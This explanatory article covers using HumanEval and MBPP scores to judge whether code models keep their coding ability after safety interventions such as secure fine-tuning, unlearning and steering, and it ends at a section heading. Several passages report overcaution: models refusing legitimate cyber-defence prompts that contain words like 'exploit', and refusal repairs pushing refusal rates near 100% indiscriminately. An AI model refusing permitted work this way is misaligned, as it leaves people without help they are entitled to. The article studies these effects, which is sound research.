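# What HumanEval and MBPP scores can and cannot show after a safety intervention on a code model

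## What are HumanEval and MBPP, and why are they run after a safety intervention?

HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) are two sets of short Python exercises, both from 2021, that measure how well a language model writes code. The model reads a description of a small function and writes the function. A grading program then runs unit tests, each of which runs the function on an input and checks the output. Researchers built the two sets to compare models with one another, but now also use them after safety interventions. These interventions can make a code model write fewer vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit), refuse requests for malware, or forget a password in its training data. To check whether the model still programs as well as it did, researchers usually compare its scores from before and after the change.

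Call any such change a safety intervention, the model before it the reference model, and the model after it the treated model. Capability retention is the claim that the treated model can still do what the reference model could do, apart from whatever the researchers meant to take away. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) puts the goal as a formula:

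$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[\mathrm{Func}(y_{\text{post}})-\mathrm{Func}(y_{\text{pre}})\big]$$

Here x is a coding prompt, y_pre and y_post are the programs that the reference and treated models write for it, Func scores how well a program works, and θ denotes the treated model's weights. The average is over 𝒫, a population of prompts that covers both security-related and general coding tasks. Nobody has a list of that population, so in practice a few hundred problems from HumanEval and MBPP stand in for it. Many of the check's possible errors come from this substitution.

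### From probabilities to a program

A code model writes a program one token at a time, a token being a fragment of text such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given everything so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model emits a stop marker or hits a length limit. The probability of a whole program is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, which Chu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scrub It Out!*, write as

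$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Small changes in token probabilities compound because the probabilities are multiplied. In a simplified case, a program has 100 tokens and exactly one acceptable token at each step. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.99 every time produces the whole program with probability 0.37. At 0.98 per token, that falls to 0.13. The effect is weaker in real code, where many continuations are acceptable, but its direction is the same.

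Models usually choose each token by greedy decoding or by sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a prompt produces the same program on every run, apart from differences caused by hardware rounding. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can produce different programs. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. Low values concentrate them on the most probable tokens, and high values spread them more evenly. Suppose that at some step the model gives `<` a probability of 0.6 and `<=` a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks `<` every time, while sampling at temperature 1 picks `<=` 40% of the time. If an intervention shifts the probabilities to 0.52 and 0.48, greedy decoding still picks `<` and the program doesn't change. This is one reason some researchers also measure the probabilities.

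### What the interventions do to ordinary coding

**Fine-tuning** continues the model's training on secure code, or rewards the model for producing it. This changes the same weights that carry the model's general skill, so that skill can suffer. In *SoK*, a survey with experiments, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two such models with their shared starting model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 119 short security-relevant tasks. The starting model wrote working code for 68.9% of the tasks, compared with 65.5% for a version fine-tuned on pairs of secure and insecure programs and 51.3% for a version trained with security-oriented reinforcement learning. On whole web applications, however, the fine-tuned version did better than the original (17.1% against 12.8%).

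Some fine-tuning instead teaches the model to refuse malicious requests, which can make it refuse harmless ones too. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), this happens because harmful training queries also contain innocent wording, and the model learns to refuse in response to that wording as well. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that, in 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition, models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them.

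Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. The basic method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the text to be forgotten. Chu and colleagues suspect that this flattens the model's probabilities across the whole vocabulary, well beyond the target text. In their tests, it cut the HumanEval score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 61.07% to 40.67%. A selective variant, which reversed training only on the sensitive strings and trained normally on the code around them, left the score at 61.65%.

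**Weight editing** changes a model's weights by arithmetic. For example, a task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's, and it can be added to a model or subtracted from it. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) found through manual inspection that applying task vectors at high strengths made the generated code less functional.

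**Steering** adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it generates code, without changing its weights. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) subtract the average activation on vulnerable code from the average on safe code and inject the result at selected attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). This reduced vulnerabilities but often made the code less correct. They think this happens because the injection also disturbs nearby components that govern whether the code works. Adding a second vector for correctness recovered much of the lost correctness.

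**Constrained decoding** changes how each token is selected. In the type-checking version that *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes, the software samples a token and checks whether the resulting text could still be extended into a well-typed program. If not, it rejects the token and samples another. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) applies similar constraints to security. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that the method can distort the model's distribution. Banning the most likely token makes the remaining options more likely, including continuations that the model would rarely have chosen and may not finish well.

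Prompting is a borderline case under the definition because it does not change the model, but it can break code too. Patir and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B criticise and revise its own programs for security, and its share of working programs on the 119 tasks fell from 68.9% to 48.7%. One task required the behaviour of the shell command `ls -1`. The revised program listed the directory without using the shell, which removed the vulnerability but caused the program to fail the functional test.

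### The problems

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote the 164 HumanEval problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, because code models train on much of GitHub, which already contains solutions to problems from many other sources. Each prompt gives a function signature (the line that names the function and its inputs) and a docstring (a comment that explains what the function should do). The prompt does not include the tests, which average 7.7 per problem.

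Problem 58 in HumanEval, a typical example, asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. One test supplies [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] and expects [2, 3]. Another supplies an empty second list and expects an empty list back. Code that produces one wrong output, crashes or times out fails the problem, with no partial credit. Difficulty varies widely. The 12-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues tested had a 0.9 chance of solving a problem about adding one to every element of a list, but a 0.005 chance of solving one about undoing a simple string cipher.

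MBPP is larger and simpler than HumanEval. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers who knew basic Python to write problems, each with a short statement, a solution and three tests. One problem is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Its tests check that the function returns False for 70 and 23, and True for 73, which is one less than twice 37. MBPP prompts normally include the tests used to grade the model's code, unlike HumanEval prompts. The median reference solution is five lines long. In a random sample of 100 problems, 58% were mathematical and 43% involved lists.

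"MBPP" can refer to several sets of problems. Austin and colleagues divided the full collection of 974 into 10 worked examples for the prompt, 500 problems for testing, 374 for fine-tuning and 90 for validation. They also checked and edited a subset by hand. This "sanitized" version has 426 problems in their paper and 427 in the copy that Google Research distributes. To interpret an MBPP score, readers need to know which set it comes from.

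A handful of tests can let a wrong program through. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval problem 58. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements shared by two lists and then converted them to a set, which does not keep order. The elements happened to stay sorted on the original test inputs, but not when both lists were [6, 8, 1]. Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+ to catch such errors. They had ChatGPT propose about 30 inputs per problem, mutated those automatically into roughly a thousand more, and compared each program's output with that of a corrected reference solution. HumanEval+ keeps the original 164 problems and has an average of about 764 tests per problem. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% with the extra tests.

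MBPP+ does the same for the sanitized MBPP. It began with 399 problems, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus* records a rise from 3.1 to 108.5 tests per problem. Both "plus" sets run on a software package called EvalPlus. Its maintainers later dropped 21 MBPP+ problems with broken tests, which left 378. They warn that this update alone can raise a model's score by about four percentage points, so a before-and-after comparison has to use the same version of MBPP+ both times.

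| Set | Problems | Tests per problem (average) | Weight of one problem, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 7.7 | 0.61 |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | about 764 | 0.61 |
| MBPP, full | 974 | 3 | 0.10 |
| MBPP, test split | 500 | 3 | 0.20 |
| MBPP, sanitized | 426 or 427 | about 3 | 0.23 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | about 108 | 0.26 |

### From passes to a score

The standard score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k programs per problem and see whether any passes, but the answer then varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and work out how often a random choice of k from those n would contain a correct one:

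$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible k-program selections that consist entirely of failures. Suppose a problem has 10 samples, of which 3 pass. For k = 1 the fraction is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30, which equals c/n. For k = 5 there are 21 ways to choose five failures from seven and 252 ways to choose any five samples from ten, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. Using 0.30 as p in the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.832. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is biased and too low on average. The benchmark score is the mean of the per-problem values.

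Safety papers mostly report pass@1. Some generate a single greedy program per problem, which scores 0 or 1, while others sample several programs and average their scores. The two methods can give widely different results for the same model. Liu and colleagues measured WizardCoder-CodeLlama, an open model with 34 billion parameters, at 73.2% on HumanEval with greedy decoding and 61.6% with sampling. Scores also depend on the sampling temperature. For one 679-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, which benefits from more varied samples. Scoring the reference model one way and the treated model the other would produce an apparent loss or gain unrelated to the intervention.

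### Why benchmarks from 2021 are still in use

Researchers run HumanEval and MBPP after a safety intervention in large part because grading is fast and needs no human. EvalPlus grades one greedily decoded program for each HumanEval+ problem in a few seconds, so a researcher can rerun the check after every training run. By contrast, Yan and Yao had unit tests for only three of their five vulnerability types, so they used GPT-4.1 as the main judge of whether code worked, and then had to validate the judge against a human annotator.

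Researchers also run these benchmarks out of habit, which is defensible because a new method needs scores that can be compared with those of older ones. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), an audit of earlier defences, reports HumanEval for one of them and both HumanEval and MBPP for another. In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) trained code models to refuse malicious requests and measured usefulness as the average pass@1 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The benchmarks are also used outside safety work. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) ran HumanEval+ 135 times, across five models and 27 styles of prompt.

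GPT-4 already scored close to 90% on HumanEval in 2023, and the strongest models have since nearly solved both benchmarks, so the scores are a poor way to rank top models. Most published safety interventions, however, involve much smaller open models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for example, scored 61% in the runs by Chu and colleagues, which leaves ample room for its score to rise or fall.

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) uses HumanEval in a typical way, to check a method that adds security guidance to the prompt. Across four models, the average HumanEval pass@1 was 79.9% with the guidance and 79.7% without, and the paper concludes that the method preserves the models' utility. But Qwen3-8B gained 5.5 points and Gemma3-4B lost 4.9. HumanEval has 164 problems, so Gemma3-4B's loss amounts to eight problems, and the average cannot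 show whether the guidance or chance caused it.

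## How are the scores used, and what damage do they catch?

When a code model's scores change by only a point or two after a safety intervention, researchers usually write that the intervention preserved the model's utility. There is no agreed threshold for how small the change has to be, and researchers have drawn this conclusion from quite different results.

An early example is SafeCoder, which He, Vero and colleagues introduced in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024). It adds security to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a pretrained model to follow requests. They mixed 1,268 security examples into an ordinary instruction-tuning set. Each example pairs a secure program with a vulnerable version, and the training acts only on the tokens that differ, making the secure ones more likely and the vulnerable ones less likely. Their reference models went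 through the same instruction tuning without the security examples. Across 60 test scenarios, the share of secure programs rose from 59–70%, depending on the model, to around 90%.

He and colleagues call this "security-for-free", but HumanEval pass@1 fell in all six models they tested, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the probability of all six falling would be 1 in 64. The real probability is higher, because the models share the same problems and security data. They also trained three cut-down versions of SafeCoder on each of two models, and all six scored below their references. SafeCoder seems more likely to lower HumanEval scores slightly than to have no effect on them. MBPP scores show no such pattern. Four models moved by 0.1 points or less, CodeLlama-7B lost 2.7 and Phi-2 gained 5.6.

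Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, reported a gain after training CodeLlama-7B and CodeGen2-7B on 4,900 commits that fixed vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. They used LoRA and IA3, which train a small number of added weights and leave the original ones frozen. With each method, they presented the fixes in four ways, as whole files, functions, blocks or single lines, which gave eight treated versions of each model. To check utility, they generated ten programs for each problem in a C++ version of HumanEval.

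In their abstract, Li and colleagues mention an improvement of 2% for CodeLlama. That was the best of the eight versions, which scored 13.96%, up from 11.95% before fine-tuning. Most of the others scored the same as the pretrained model or lower. One version of CodeGen2 fell from 9.93% to 6.16%, which means it produced over a third fewer working programs. Li and colleagues still conclude that their fine-tuned models "do not have performance degradation" in writing correct code.

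They base this on a Fisher exact test for each problem, which compares the ten programs from before training with the ten from after. With so few programs, the test misses large changes. For example, a fall from four successes in ten to none gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A model that succeeds in only 12% of its attempts has few problems on which it could fall that far.

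The security tests in the same study showed a loss that the benchmark did not. On 26 C++ prompts, 82.4% of the pretrained CodeLlama's programs compiled, compared with 67.6% after LoRA training on functions. Li and colleagues read through failures of this kind and found that the most common cause was the use of undeclared names. The model's C++ HumanEval score barely changed after the same training, going from 11.95% to 11.83%.

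Some later methods try to prevent such losses during training. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *PROSEC*, noticed that a model trained only on security fixes could overuse them. Suppose the secure examples all call a function named `sanitize`, which strips dangerous characters from text. The model may then call it everywhere, even in a program that only prints a line to the terminal, where removing characters can change the output. A unit test would catch this if one of its inputs contained such characters. Xu and colleagues therefore added training examples in which the ordinary program is the preferred answer to an ordinary request. They report that their models were 25.2% to 35.4% more secure than models trained on SafeCoder's data, with no loss of utility.

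Some researchers combine the two benchmarks into one score. *MoCHA*, for example, averages HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Averaging can hide a loss on one benchmark. With SafeCoder, Phi-2 fell 2.2 points on HumanEval and rose 5.6 on MBPP, which would average to a gain of 1.7.

In *UNBIND*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) instead report the number of problems solved on each benchmark. They compare their method, also called UNBIND, with fourteen others that try to make a code model stop reproducing particular programs.

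| Source | Model | Decoding | HumanEval, before → after (%) | MBPP, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | StarCoder-1B | sampling, temperature 0.2 | 20.4 → 19.4 | 24.2 → 24.2 |
| He and colleagues | StarCoder-3B | sampling, temperature 0.2 | 30.7 → 28.0 | 31.9 → 31.9 |
| He and colleagues | CodeLlama-7B | sampling, temperature 0.2 | 36.8 → 35.9 | 37.8 → 35.1 |
| He and colleagues | Phi-2-2.7B | sampling, temperature 0.2 | 48.3 → 46.1 | 32.0 → 37.6 |
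| He and colleagues | Llama2-7B | sampling, temperature 0.2 | 13.3 → 11.8 | 19.5 → 19.6 |
| He and colleagues | Mistral-7B | sampling, temperature 0.2 | 35.2 → 33.7 | 35.3 → 35.4 |
| Li and colleagues | CodeLlama-7B, best version | 10 samples per problem | 11.95 → 13.96 (C++) | not used |
| Li and colleagues | CodeGen2-7B, a weak version | 10 samples per problem | 9.93 → 6.16 (C++) | not used |
| Shan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeSearchNet | one greedy program | 47.6 → 46.3 (HumanEval+) | 59.5 → 57.9 (MBPP+) |
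| Shan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, The Stack | one greedy program | 55.5 → 55.5 (HumanEval+) | 61.6 → 62.4 (MBPP+) |
| Shan and colleagues | CodeLlama-7B, CodeSearchNet | one greedy program | 23.2 → 22.0 (HumanEval+) | 33.1 → 34.1 (MBPP+) |
| Shan and colleagues | CodeLlama-7B, The Stack | one greedy program | 22.0 → 22.0 (HumanEval+) | 43.1 → 43.1 (MBPP+) |

None of these scores comes with a margin of error. He and colleagues repeated some training runs with five random seeds, but they did so to show how much security varied. Li and colleagues report only problem-by-problem tests. Shan and colleagues give 95% intervals for how well some treated models predict related code, but not for the number of problems solved.

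### A model that forgets by breaking

Code unlearning is a good test of the check because a model can appear to forget a program by losing the ability to write code. To create models with something to forget, Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B on 300 Python programs, mixed with other code, until the models could reproduce long stretches of those programs. They did this once with code from CodeSearchNet and once with code from The Stack, two collections of open-source code. This gave four adapted models, which serve as the reference models.

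Each method then had to make an adapted model stop reproducing the 300 programs. The researchers gave the model the start of each program and measured how closely its continuation overlapped with the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Selected results for Qwen on CodeSearchNet:

| Model | Overlap with the 300 programs | HumanEval+ solved (of 164) | MBPP+ solved (of 378) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before adaptation | 0.085 | 121 | 246 |
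| Adapted model (the reference) | 0.485 | 78 | 225 |
| Adapted without the 300 programs | 0.091 | 71 | 227 |
| UNBIND | 0.0042 | 76 | 219 |
| GradDiff | 0.0041 | 0 | 0 |
| CU | 0.038 | 69 | 53 |
| FLAT | 0.076 | 43 | 200 |
| RMU | 0.481 | 76 | 221 |
| CodeEraser | 0.387 | 82 | 227 |

GradDiff trains the model to make the programs to be forgotten less likely, while training normally on other code. Judged only by overlap, it does as well as UNBIND. But the GradDiff model stopped reproducing the 300 programs because it could no longer write programs at all. It solved no problems on either benchmark, and its perplexity on ordinary code rose from 3 to about 26,000. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

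The collapse depended on the settings as well as the method. On The Stack, Shan and colleagues ran GradDiff for 10 updates instead of 65, with a higher learning rate and less weight on the ordinary code. The resulting Qwen model still solved 91 HumanEval+ problems, the same as its reference, and 242 MBPP+ problems, nine more than its reference. It also forgot less, with the overlap falling by 60% instead of 99%.

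UNBIND is a steering method that uses two directions in the space of activations at one layer. The first is a detector, which Shan and colleagues compute by comparing activations on the 300 programs with activations on other code. The second is the direction in which a push should most reduce the probability of the memorised tokens. For an activation h, the method computes

$$\tilde{h}=h-\kappa\,m(h)\,a(h)\,v$$

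Here a(h) is how far the detector's reading exceeds its average on ordinary code, and m(h) is a gate that equals 1 when this excess passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The vector v is the second direction, and κ sets the strength. The gate should be 0 on most ordinary code, which leaves the activation unchanged.

The gate prevents large losses on MBPP+. When Shan and colleagues removed it and pushed along v at every position, the number of MBPP+ problems solved fell to zero in three of the four settings and to 37 in the fourth. With the gate, UNBIND lost at most two HumanEval+ problems and six MBPP+ problems.

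A method can also keep its coding scores by changing the model very little. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representations of the target text, solved 76 and 221 problems but barely reduced the overlap. CodeEraser, a selective unlearning method, did little better at forgetting here. The comparison may be unfair, because Chu and colleagues built CodeEraser to remove short sensitive strings, and Shan and colleagues used it on much longer passages of code. A steady coding score means little until there is evidence that the intervention worked.

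### Why one benchmark is not enough

Conformal Unlearning (CU) extends the prompt with deletion instructions and the opening of a similar program from a stored catalogue, without editing the model's weights or activations. On Qwen with CodeSearchNet, it kept 69 of the 78 HumanEval+ problems that the reference model solved, a loss that a researcher might have called modest. On MBPP+ it solved 53 problems, down from 225. MBPP+ scores also fell much further than HumanEval+ scores in the other three settings.

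Shan and colleagues do not explain the gap. Since the weights did not change, the model presumably still has the same underlying skill but the longer prompt interferes with it. The prompt may interfere more with MBPP problems, which are short requests in plain English, than with HumanEval problems, which give the model a half-written function to continue. Whatever the cause, someone who uses the model with CU switched on still gets worse performance.

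FLAT caused a larger loss on HumanEval+ than on MBPP+, so MBPP+ is not always the more sensitive test. FLAT trains the model to answer with a fixed comment, "# Code removed by request.", in place of the target program. On Qwen with CodeSearchNet, the loss was 35 of 78 problems (45%) on HumanEval+ and 25 of 225 (11%) on MBPP+. One possible reason is that HumanEval prompts look more like the unfinished code that the model learned to answer with the comment.

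Composite scores can bury the difference again. Shan and colleagues summarise utility as

$$U=\left[\prod_{j=1}^{4}\min(1,r_j)\right]^{1/4}$$

where each r is the treated model's result divided by the reference model's. The four results are the two benchmarks, perplexity on ordinary code (turned upside down, because lower is better) and overlap with the real continuations of ordinary code. The cap at 1 stops a gain on one measure from paying for a loss on another, and a zero on any of them makes the whole product zero, so GradDiff gets a utility of zero.

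A severe loss on one benchmark lowers the total less. CU's four ratios are 0.88 on HumanEval+, 0.24 on MBPP+, 1 on perplexity and 0.76 on overlap, which gives a utility of 0.63. Shan and colleagues then take the harmonic mean of utility and forgetting, and CU scores 75 out of 100. NPO-KL solved more problems than the reference model on both benchmarks (79 and 228) but forgot less, and it scored 72. CU ranks higher despite losing three quarters of its MBPP+ problems, so the separate results have to be reported alongside the composite score.

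### Which model counts as the original?

Adaptation had already damaged the Qwen model before unlearning began. It reduced the number of HumanEval+ problems solved from 121 to 78, a drop of more than a third, and the number of MBPP+ problems solved from 246 to 225. UNBIND's small losses of 2 and 6 are measured from that lower level. Compared with the base model, the final model solves 45 fewer HumanEval+ problems and 27 fewer MBPP+ problems.

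The adapted model is the right reference for measuring what UNBIND did, because Shan and colleagues applied the method to that model. The base model is better for measuring what a developer has lost by the end of the whole process. Unlearning researchers have a third candidate, a model that went through the same adaptation without the 300 programs, since perfect forgetting should produce such a model. This third model solved 71 and 227 problems. Its low HumanEval+ count suggests that the adaptation as a whole, rather than the 300 programs in particular, caused the damage.

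Comparing that third model with the reference model shows roughly how much the counts move for reasons unrelated to unlearning. The two had nearly the same training and no unlearning, yet across the four settings they differ by up to 7 problems on HumanEval+ and up to 11 on MBPP+. UNBIND's changes are all within those limits.

A weakened reference probably also makes the check less sensitive. The model cannot lose a problem it has already stopped solving, and those it still solves are likely to be the easier ones. The treated model may even appear to improve. On The Stack, plain gradient ascent, which often damages models, raised the number of MBPP+ problems Qwen solved from 233 to 254. The base model had solved 246, so gradient ascent may have undone some of the harm from adaptation.

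SafeCoder's results also depend on which model they are compared with. The pretrained CodeLlama-7B scored 28.6% on HumanEval. Ordinary instruction tuning raised the score to 36.8%, while instruction tuning with SafeCoder raised it to 35.9%. SafeCoder therefore scores 7.3 points above the pretrained model but 0.9 below the instruction-tuned one. He and colleagues report all three scores but judge SafeCoder mainly against the instruction-tuned model. This comparison is fairer because the two models' training differs only in the security examples.

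### Does the output limit explain the missing 43 problems?

The way the test was run may account for some of the 43 lost HumanEval+ problems. According to the appendix of *UNBIND*, each model generated one program per problem, using greedy decoding and at most 128 new tokens. A program that exceeds the limit is cut off and usually fails. The limit was the same for the base and adapted models, so it can explain a gap between them only if adaptation changed how the models write. This is plausible because the adapted model had trained on code from real repositories and may have learned to write longer functions or open them with comments.

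Formatting could have a similar effect. Before grading, Shan and colleagues repaired the indentation of HumanEval+ answers and cut off any text after the function. They cleaned MBPP+ answers with a different routine from the EvalPlus package. A change in how the model lays out its code could therefore cause failures on one benchmark but not the other. Either this or a real loss of skill that mainly affected harder problems would fit the results for Qwen on CodeSearchNet, where the model lost 36% of the HumanEval+ problems and 9% of the MBPP+ problems after adaptation.

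Results from the other models give little support for a simple explanation. CodeLlama, adapted on CodeSearchNet with the same limit and cleaning, showed the opposite pattern, losing 3 HumanEval+ problems and 33 MBPP+ problems. Shan and colleagues did not vary the limit on either benchmark, so we don't know how many of the 43 it accounts for. Rerunning the base and adapted models with a limit of, say, 512 tokens would answer this and take little compute.

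Li and colleagues may have had the same problem. They describe only one set of generation settings, with a 100-token limit chosen to suit their short security prompts. If they kept that limit for the C++ HumanEval, it would have cut off many longer solutions, which would help explain why the pretrained CodeLlama started at only 12%.

### Checks matched to the model's job

HumanEval and MBPP suit a model whose job is to write code, but a model with another job needs a different test. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, applied this idea in SafeTune, a software library for restoring refusals that a model has lost through ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, code, general instructions, medicine or law, then applied various repairs. Their plan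 assigns HumanEval and MBPP to the models fine-tuned on code, GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) to those fine-tuned on mathematics, and exam questions in the relevant field to those fine-tuned on medicine or law. The models fine-tuned on general instructions get no additional task test, only the instruction-following test given to every model. The plan also includes a perplexity test on Wikipedia text.

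SCRUB, a repair method with no term in its objective to protect the model's abilities, lowered a mathematics model's GSM8K score to 0.000. Seth and colleagues note that they saw this failure only because they scored ability alongside refusals. In a separate medical case, they added a safety task vector to a model at full strength. The model's score on medical exam questions fell to 20.7%, worse than guessing among four options, and it also refused fewer harmful requests. At a fifth of that strength, the model scored 50.0%, close to its 50.6% before the repair.

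Seth and colleagues found that a repair called NPO raised the average refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter code model from 13.6% to 99.1%, the highest figure in that comparison. They report no HumanEval or MBPP score alongside this result, and they warn that the average does not distinguish proper refusals from indiscriminate ones. A model that refused every request would score 100%. Either benchmark would at least show whether the repaired model can still write a simple function.

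Together, the two benchmarks reliably catch severe damage. Shan and colleagues tested fifteen methods in four settings, producing 60 treated models. In three of these models, perplexity on ordinary code rose above 26,000, and all three solved no problems on either benchmark. In the next worst model, perplexity only tripled, from 2.1 to 6.3. That model still solved 58 HumanEval+ problems, down from 91, but its MBPP+ count dropped from 233 to 15.

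## How large must a drop be before it is more than noise?

A drop from 78 solved problems to none is clearly more than noise, even without a statistical test. But most safety papers report changes of one to five points, and scores can move that much for reasons unrelated to the intervention.

Start with a single score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar problems that nobody has written down. The benchmark score is then an estimate of the score on the whole pool. Its standard error, the typical size of the miss, is

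$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the score and n the number of problems. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For a pass@1 of 80%, that is ±6.1 points on the 164 problems of HumanEval and ±4.0 points on the 378 of MBPP+.

The pool is imaginary, since Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand, but it helps separate a model's results on these problems from how it would do on similar ones. Suppose both models use greedy decoding, and the reference model solves 130 of the 164 problems while the treated model solves 125. A rerun will usually confirm that difference. But developers want to know whether the treated model would also do worse on other problems of the same kind, and a difference of five may be too small to tell.

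### Comparing the models problem by problem

Both models answer the same problems, so their scores are not independent. Checking whether the intervals around the two scores overlap ignores this. If the scores were independent, the difference between two HumanEval scores at 80% would have a standard error of 4.4 points, and a drop would have to exceed 8.7 points to fall outside the 95% range.

The scores are not independent, because both models attempt the same problems and the treated model is usually a lightly modified copy of the reference. A hard set of problems lowers both scores and an easy set raises both. Most of this shared luck disappears in the subtraction, and what remains comes from the problems on which the models disagree. Each problem falls into one of four cells:

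| | Treated model passes | Treated model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference model passes** | both pass | lost (L) |
| **Reference model fails** | gained (G) | both fail |

A flip is a problem in either the "lost" or the "gained" cell. With L problems lost and G gained out of n,

$$\text{flip rate } f=\frac{L+G}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{net change}=\frac{G-L}{n}$$

The net change is the difference between the two scores, which is all that most papers print. To find its standard error, give each problem a value of −1 if the treated model lost it, +1 if it gained it and 0 otherwise. The net change is the average of these values. Squaring them turns every flip into a 1, so the average square is f, and the variance is f minus the square of the average change. If the true change is zero, the second term vanishes. Averaging over n problems divides the variance by n, which gives

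$$SE(\text{net change})\approx\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{L+G}}{n}$$

The standard error, in problems, is the square root of the number of flips, so with 16 flips a net change of four problems in either direction is ordinary. At a flip rate of 10%, the standard error on HumanEval is 2.5 points, a little over half the figure from treating the two scores as independent.

### McNemar's test

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this table to test whether a model has lost ability, an idea that goes back to a 1947 paper by the statistician Quinn McNemar. The 2026 paper studies compression, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers in fewer bits, but the comparison has the same form as a check after a safety intervention.

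If the two models are equally able, a flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The flips then behave like tosses of a fair coin, and the p-value is the probability of at least L heads in L + G tosses:

$$p=\frac{1}{2^{L+G}}\sum_{k=L}^{L+G}\binom{L+G}{k}$$

The calculation leaves out problems that both models pass or both fail. Kübler and colleagues call the test exact because it uses these coin-toss probabilities directly, whereas McNemar used an approximation. The test is one-sided because only an excess of losses counts as evidence.

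Here are two ways in which a HumanEval score can fall from 130 problems to 125:

| | Many flips | Few flips |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 118 | 125 |
| Lost | 12 | 5 |
| Gained | 7 | 0 |
| Both fail | 27 | 34 |
| Net change | −3.0 points | −3.0 points |
| Flip rate | 11.6% | 3.0% |
| Standard error of the net change | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| One-sided p | 0.18 | 0.03 |

A paper that reports "79.3% before, 76.2% after" could be describing either case. Equally able models would produce a drop at least this lopsided about one time in six in the first case and about one time in thirty in the second. Readers can't tell which case applies unless the paper also reports the number of flips or the results for each problem.

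In a one-sided test, four losses with no gains give a p-value of 0.06, so a drop needs at least five losses to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The smallest drop that can be significant is therefore 3.0 points on HumanEval and 1.3 points on MBPP+. A two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.06 even for five losses and no gains, so researchers need to choose the one-sided test before they see the results.

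Some of the drops described earlier may be noise. On Qwen with CodeSearchNet, UNBIND solved two fewer HumanEval+ problems than its reference, which could not have been significant. It also solved six fewer MBPP+ problems, which would be significant only if the models disagreed on no more than eight problems (seven lost and one gained gives p = 0.035, eight lost and two gained gives p = 0.055). Gemma3-4B solved eight fewer HumanEval problems when researchers added security guidance to its prompt. That drop would be significant if the outcome changed on at most 18 problems, but the number that changed cannot be worked out from the paper's two scores.

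With enough questions, the same test can detect drops that look trivial. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 questions from six datasets, none of them about coding, then reran it with its attention computations and the memory that feeds them in an 8-bit format. The 8-bit version missed 1,241 questions that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 1,042 that the original had missed. That is a net drop of 0.79 points, with a standard error of 0.19 and a p-value of 1.69 × 10⁻⁵. Treating the two scores as independent would have more than doubled the standard error, to about 0.44 points, and made the result borderline. Another compressed version changed almost as many answers, but the losses and gains balanced (1,095 and 1,106), and the test detected no degradation. On HumanEval, a drop of 0.79 points would be about one problem.

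### How often the test misses a real loss

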